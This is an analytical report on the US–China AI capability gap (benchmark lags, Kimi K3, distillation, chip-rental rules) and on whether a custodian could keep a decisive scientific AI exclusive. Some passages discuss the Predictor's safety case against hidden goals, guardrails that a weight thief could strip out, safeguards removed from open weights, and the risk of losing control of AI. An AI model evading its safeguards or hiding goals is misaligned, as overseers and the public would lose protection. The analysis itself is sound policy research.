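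CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, uses a similar method. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which gives the model an even chance when θ equals δ. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

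CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. The choice of benchmarks seems to explain most of the difference. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on an unpublished programming test V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so its figure is more credible than DeepSeek's. But outsiders cannot check the unpublished tests, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China and may welcome evidence of an American lead.

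A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to public questions or train on them by accident. But it may be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers to keep their questions secret, and those versions sometimes work slightly worse.

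The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the gap at four to eight months in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other organisations' data. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the institute's own results on hacking tasks, where the lag shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. That month, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that Z.ai's new model was about as capable overall as a six-month-old American one.

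| Source | Follower | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models | December 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

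Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models' shortfall in performance fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. These percentages cannot be converted into months. When the best models already score above 90 per cent on a test, a difference of a few points may represent a long period of progress or almost none.

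American companies' leads over one another were much shorter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released four models between 5 February and 5 March 2026 that scored within 1.4 points of one another on Epoch AI's index. China was following several companies at once.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, K3 was by far the largest open-weight model yet. In a test of building web pages, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had been out for 37 days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been out for seven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 also beat Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, in a broader ranking and cost 40 per cent less. American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot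 AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

Moonshot itself said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the list included no hacking tests, no tests of very long documents and hardly any serious mathematics. Other tests gave very different estimates of the lag.

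| Test | K3's result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages (Arena) | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Artificial Analysis index, weighted towards everyday work | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 5 to 7 weeks |
| Epoch AI's index, as scaling01 calculated it from early results | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

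Hacking was one of K3's weaker areas. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. But it finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

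Clark, an Anthropic co-founder with a stake in the comparison, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi judged K3 to be at least four months behind and probably six. On this evidence, four to six months is a reasonable overall estimate of the lag. China had caught up in some kinds of programming, which many customers pay for, but was still well behind in mathematics and hacking.

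Even a lag of this size could matter in such a fast-moving field. According to scaling01, the length of programming task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. If so, a follower six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. Soviet copies of IBM computers suffered in the same way from being late.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these lags run from one public release to another, but companies use their models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to its model Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the true gap is larger than the measured one only if American companies wait longer to release theirs. The analyst scaling01 thinks American companies do wait longer, perhaps by a month, because they do more safety testing. scaling01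 also suspected that by July OpenAI and Anthropic had finished much stronger models and were holding them back because the legal position on releasing them was unclear.

The usual method measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level, so it also ignores any American model that the follower cannot yet match. K3's lag of about five months on Epoch AI's index would have been the same if Mythos Preview had never existed. A forward-looking lag is the time a follower will need to reach today's best model. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview would score 161 on the index, and Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027 if their trend continued. That would be 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a range of about 9 to 14 months.

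This estimate depends on a converted score and a straight line through past results, so it could easily be wrong by several months. But a company deciding whether to rely on its lead needs the forward-looking figure to judge how long its newest model will remain unmatched.

### Distillation

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into the part that comes from China's own chips, data and talent and the part that comes from the United States. They count smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and distillation as American sources. Distillation is training one AI model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It does not give the follower the original model's weights, so the follower has to train a capable model of its own to benefit.

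Independent work is part of the explanation. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and the company has released language models since March 2021, before there was a strong commercial chatbot to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how companies with little computing power compete by using it more efficiently. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models three or four times its size. Chinese developers also learn from one another's published models, and American developers can learn from them too.

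The evidence of distillation comes mostly from American companies and unnamed insiders. In September 2026 Anthropic said it suspected that nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models were part of distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible. Moonshot had told Chinese media in July that the performance of its K3 model came from the company's own improvements to the model's basic design. Both statements appear in 陳 (2026), *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, a Taiwanese summary of Reuters reporting.

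Both statements could be largely true. Anthropic's count of exchanges does not measure how much they improved a model. Moonshot could have made original changes to K3's design and still trained it partly on Claude's answers. Neither company has published the records that would settle the matter, and both have commercial reasons for their positions.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a follower would find few good answers to copy. But a company could get the same uneven results without copying anyone if it concentrated on the programming skills that customers pay for. A sudden improvement is also ambiguous evidence of distillation. By scaling01's measurements, Chinese models have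 been improving faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could the relative ease of following a known path, or luck at the two companies that were improving fastest.

The best evidence that distillation mattered comes from the period when it became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. One person familiar with the project blamed the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot had switched to other American companies' models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.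 If that is right, Moonshot thought distillation was worth continuing even if it had to use different models.

A few people's accounts of late products are weak evidence for a general conclusion, and a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame foreigners. Still, the reports make it likely that distillation contributed something. thezvi called K3 "somewhat distilled", and the public evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate. It is even harder to estimate how many months Moonshot saved, just as it is hard to estimate how much time Klaus Fuchs saved the Soviet Union.

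A company running stolen weights from the best American model would have no lag. No Chinese model that outsiders have tested looks like a stolen copy. But public benchmarks cover only the models that followers choose to release, and a government could use a stolen model in secret, so the benchmarks can't rule out a theft.

### Rented chips

Access to advanced AI can also be limited by restricting the chips that train and run the models. Chinese companies cannot freely import the best American chips, but until late 2026 they could legally rent them in other countries' data centres. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing Moonshot's K3. If so, the company's most famous model depended on American hardware, whether or not it also depended on American models.

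The US Commerce Department restricted this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre abroad now needs American permission before it gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. According to 陳, exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also require licences. 陳 cites a report by The Information that Moonshot had already cancelled a $150 million deal to use newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The company has since rented more computing power in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips.

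Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, which would delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. If new Chinese models were still as close to the leaders on release but came every twelve months instead of six, the average lag would grow by three months, because the followers would spend longer waiting with an old model. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast a gap of up to nine months. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

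The timing makes it harder to find out what distillation contributed. GLM-5.5 was already late when the chip rule took effect, so its first delay is some evidence about the effect of the safeguards alone. The Chinese companies now face both restrictions, so if K4 is disappointing, analysts will not be able to tell from its scores which one was responsible.

### Cheaper to follow, dearer to lead

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, even as the amount needed to stay in front grows. Figures from Epoch AI show both trends. In May 2025 a new version of DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly higher on the group's index than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had three months before, though DeepSeek had trained it with about an eighth as many calculations. Among the leaders, OpenAI used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and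 by July 2025 the American company xAI had used about 24 times as many for Grok 4.

Six months after xAI released Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same using little more than 1 per cent as many calculations. That comparison exaggerates the follower's advantage. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with far fewer calculations, so xAI was not especially efficient. These totals also exclude failed experiments, which can be a large part of the cost of developing a model.

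A follower can avoid many such failures. It knows from the leader's product that an ability is possible (the demonstration effect), and it can learn from published research which methods work. It also trains later, with better chips and methods, and may be able to learn from the leader's outputs. The leader has to discover what works, usually by training larger models before anyone knows whether they will be worth the money. Mythos Preview is rumoured to have around 10 trillion weights, more than three times as many as K3. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one recent year as the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

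A given level of ability has also become cheaper to use. UK AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, an American model of similar hacking ability released five months earlier. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at list prices and V4 Pro cost $0.28. American companies also learn to provide old abilities more cheaply, so this is not simply a Chinese advantage. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, which was about as capable.

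Open-weight models spread these savings well beyond China. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. A hacking ability that only a few American companies could offer in early 2026 was therefore available to anyone with suitable computers a few months later.

The leader's position therefore depends on continued spending. A lag of four to six months suggests that Chinese companies might catch up within a year if American companies stopped improving their models, but tilmanr and Schaeffer point out that the current lag is a poor guide to what would happen if American companies slowed down. Followers that learn from American models through distillation would also slow, while those that rely mainly on their own research would keep going. How quickly China could catch up thus depends largely on how much distillation has contributed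 to its progress, which is unclear from the public evidence.

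## Can a custodian keep a decisive scientific AI exclusive?

American AI companies lead their Chinese followers by only a few months, but they sell access to most of their models, which lets competitors copy the models' answers. A custodian that kept its system to itself would prevent this copying. Its system might also be more valuable than a chatbot, for example if it could predict which drug, material or weapon design would work.

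### The Scientist AI proposal

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a detailed plan for such a system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its core, called the Predictor. A user gives the Predictor a statement, for example that a certain compound will shrink a certain tumour, and it returns the probability that the statement is true.

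Today's language models learn to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues think that both steps can give a model goals nobody intended. In their design, the training data would present most text as claims somebody made, and only measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts. The Predictor would be trained to find the best explanation for all of this data, including why people made those claims. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. Training would never reward it for the effects of its answers, so it should have no incentive to influence the world.

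The paper also derives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. As an illustration, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* and *C* should both be small, but they have not measured them.

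This safety case covers only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals of its own. LawZero acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the case does not by itself cover deliberate misuse by people. A guardrail would withhold answers with too high an estimated probability of harm, but it is separate code, so someone who stole the Predictor's weights could run the Predictor without the guardrail. Bengio told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a predictor can become an agent if someone repeatedly asks it which action is most likely to achieve a goal. An aggressor would want honest predictions as much as anyone, so a great deal would depend on who held the system.

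Nobody has yet built a full-scale version, which Bengio expects to cost billions.

### The argument that exclusivity cannot last

Several writers doubt that anyone could keep a powerful AI or its discoveries exclusive, although none was writing about exactly this case. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think it is "likely impossible given the scale required" to keep secret a national project to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that a serious attempt to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging". Goldwasser has a similar doubt, but about mathematical discoveries rather than the systems that produce them.

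*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites Toby Ord's study of the atomic bomb. Ord thinks key ideas would leak even from an AI project with security like Los Alamos's, and that rival teams would stay close behind. He made this argument to warn developers against delaying safety research in the hope of a long lead at the end.

Together these writers' reasons make an argument with four premises:

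1. Rivals will learn that the AI works, because the custodian will use what it discovers.
2. Some of the people who build or run it will leak what they know.
3. Other teams will work out how to build one themselves.
4. The cost of matching it will keep falling.

The short gaps between recent AI models and the falling cost of catching up support the last two premises well. Leaks are likely but not certain, since IBM's cipher designers and the NSA kept a code-breaking technique out of the open literature for about sixteen years.

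A custodian might also hide for a while that its AI works, as the leading AI companies did for months with their progress on encryption. A single new alloy or drug would not reveal an AI, because human chemists might have found it, but a steady run of discoveries in unrelated fields would be much harder to explain without one.

### For ever, for long enough, or against anyone

People who say that exclusivity cannot last may mean that a custodian cannot keep the AI exclusive forever, cannot do so for long enough to matter, or cannot exclude anyone at all. The four premises support some of these conclusions better than others.

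Exclusivity will probably not last for ever. If the chance of a leak or a rediscovery stays above some minimum every year, one of them will almost certainly happen eventually. Greek fire is a rare exception, because the Byzantines lost the secret before any rival is known to have learned it. But a custodian may not need to keep its advantage for ever.

How long a custodian needs to keep the AI exclusive depends on what it wants to do with the time. A few months may be enough to repair important software, but replacing the world's encryption takes years. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid leap in military power and could also defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. They also expect that rivals who saw the leap coming would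 interfere before the project was finished.

Exclusivity has held against most states, which have never had nuclear weapons, stealth aircraft or machines for printing the most advanced chips. A custodian could lose its monopoly to one strong rival and still keep the technology from nearly everybody else.

### Fixed abilities and the moving frontier

Toner distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning the best AI in the world at any given time, and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive each year, while reproducing a fixed ability soon gets much cheaper. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

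She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors would need to watch only a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

A scientific AI could be decisive by designing one particular weapon or by keeping its holder ahead of rivals. The ability to design a particular weapon is fixed, and it will spread. A holder that relies on staying ahead can lose every old ability in turn and still lead, provided it keeps improving. Toner says her argument does not apply to the frontier. She considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build the largest clusters.

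Since a given ability will spread, Toner wants governments to use the delay for defence. Her "adaptation buffer" begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when it is widely available. During that time, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. They could lengthen the buffer by forecasting better or by taking modest measures to delay wide release. In April 2026, Anthropic used a similar delay with its model Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The company first gave access to a small group of American technology companies so that they could secure important systems.

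The buffer may be too short, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading models at hacking, while some infrastructure software goes unpatched for years. Toner admits that if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once, "I don't particularly like our chances". She is also less hopeful that adaptation would protect people from an AI that escaped human control.

### The case for guarding weights and chips

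Toner was partly answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. Chips could also report their location and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. To protect model weights, companies would limit access to staff who need it and vet those staff more thoroughly, with help from intelligence agencies.

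They argue for restricting access mainly because attackers have the advantage in some fields. A designed virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, so giving everyone the same AI would not protect everyone equally. They also argue that chips are a good thing to control because governments can count and inspect them, and because computing power largely determines how capable an AI is.

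But Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced AI from terrorists and small pariah states, and do not claim that one state could keep it to itself. They say it is implausible that security could be good enough to stop a superpower. Trying to achieve such security could take years and would drive away foreign talent, since more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They also reject a single national project that seeks a monopoly, because they expect rivals to sabotage it, by bombing its data centres if necessary. Even against terrorists, they write, nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution". They would use the time it gains to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, much as Toner would. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strict controls should be and how long they should last.

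They do give one reason why a lead might last. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. If this made AI progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a rival six months behind would lack five years of progress at today's pace. The first developer's advantage might then persist "for years—or indefinitely".

This is the best argument that a short lead could be decisive, but it depends on more than the speed of research. Rivals could automate their research too. The custodian would have to turn its discoveries into weapons or defences within those few months, and factories may not speed up as much as research. A year after Hiroshima, the United States still had only about nine atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman add that developers are also most likely to lose control of the AI when progress is very rapid.

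### Nine nuclear states

Eighty-one years after the first atomic test, nine states have nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) credit a strong system of treaties and inspections for this limited spread. They argue that the system worked because fissile material is hard to obtain and the plants that make it are hard to hide. Nuclear nonproliferation is the best precedent for keeping a decisive technology from most of the world.

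Nuclear arms control is a poor precedent for a single custodian. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in four years to the Soviet Union, the rival it most feared. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because by then the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The controls also achieved less than the count of nine nuclear-armed states suggests, since many states never tried to build a bomb.

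Theft is a greater danger for AI than it was for the bomb, because a thief can copy a model's weights whole. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb but still needed years to build a plutonium industry. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Weights contain everything the model learned in training, so a thief would need little tacit knowledge to use them. Training a better model would take much more of that knowledge, and a custodian that kept improving its own model could regain the lead.

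The thief would still need a great many chips to run thousands of AI researchers at once. This is a serious obstacle for a terrorist group or a small state, but less of one for China, which already has large computing clusters. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. As AI becomes more efficient, the same ability will require fewer chips, as in Toner's imaginary world of shrinking bombs.

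A custodian could keep the weights secure and still lose exclusive use of the discoveries, because a scientific AI is useful for its answers, and a rival who obtains an answer doesn't need the AI. Even a bare probability could produce the demonstration effect. If rival scientists learned that the Predictor was 99 per cent sure a new kind of sensor would work, they would know it was worth looking for. In Bengio's design, the system could also return the chain of statements behind its answer, much like a proof sketch, which would give away much more. The custodian could ask fewer questions or share the answers with fewer people, but it would then benefit less from the AI.

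AI may also weaken the controls that have kept the number of nuclear states at nine. Allison and Herzog argue that AI could supply some of the knowledge that bomb-makers now have to learn from experience. They worry that commercial demand for AI will continuously improve the tools for hiding a weapons programme, while inspectors usually get better tools only after a crisis. Montgomery is more doubtful, because states with weak institutions have often struggled to adopt new technology.

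### Pressure to share

A custodian may also grant others access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reports that Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos. Bengio objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". Within ten days of the Mythos announcement, the Bank of England had pressed for British banks to get access and said that Anthropic had promised it. The White House was preparing to let federal departments use a version, although Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

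None of this gave Mythos to a rival, but each new user was another possible source of leaks. Nolan also expects the episode to make other countries more eager to have AI that does not depend on the United States. Restricting access may therefore reduce theft but encourage other countries to develop the same capabilities independently.

Bengio would prefer the custodian to be a coalition of governments under a treaty that lets them verify one another's conduct. It would start with perhaps ten democracies and eventually include the whole world. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that the members might together oppress everyone else, or one of them might seize control. A coalition would have more insiders who could leak, but it would leave fewer states outside with a reason to steal the AI or build their own.

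### A calculation with invented rates

Stopping spies may gain a custodian less time than it hopes, because a rival could also get the AI by rediscovery or transfer. Suppose that theft, rediscovery and transfer have constant, independent yearly rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Theft alone would take five years on average. With all three routes open, the rates add up to 0.6 a year, so the average time until the AI spreads is 1/0.6, or about 1.7 years. The chance that it is still exclusive after *t* years is *e*^(−0.6*t*).

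| Case | Total yearly rate | Average time to spread | Still exclusive after 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes open | 0.6 | 1.7 years | 74% | 30% | 5% |
| No theft | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 82% | 45% | 14% |
| No theft or transfer | 0.3 | 3.3 years | 86% | 55% | 22% |
| All routes open, three rivals trying to rediscover it | 1.2 | 10 months | 55% | 9% | 0.2% |

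Ending theft would extend the monopoly by only ten months, because rediscovery and transfer would still be possible. Ending rediscovery alone would add as much time as ending both theft and transfer, but a custodian has little control over what other laboratories work out. With all three routes open, the custodian would probably keep its monopoly long enough if it needed only six months, but it would almost certainly lose it within five years.

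The rates are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, which probably would not stay constant. If falling costs doubled the rate of rediscovery every year, the chance of remaining exclusive for two years would drop from 30 to 15 per cent. The routes also affect one another. A stolen paper can speed up rediscovery, and strict secrecy can slow the custodian's own researchers, as it probably did at GCHQ.

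The model also treats spread as a single event that is as likely in the first week as in any later one. But a rival needs time to gather chips and train a model, so the first few months may be safer than the table shows. The calculation covers one fixed version of the AI and leaves out any better version the custodian builds in the meantime. It also treats all recipients as equal, although losing the AI to one cautious government would be very different from having its weights published on the internet.
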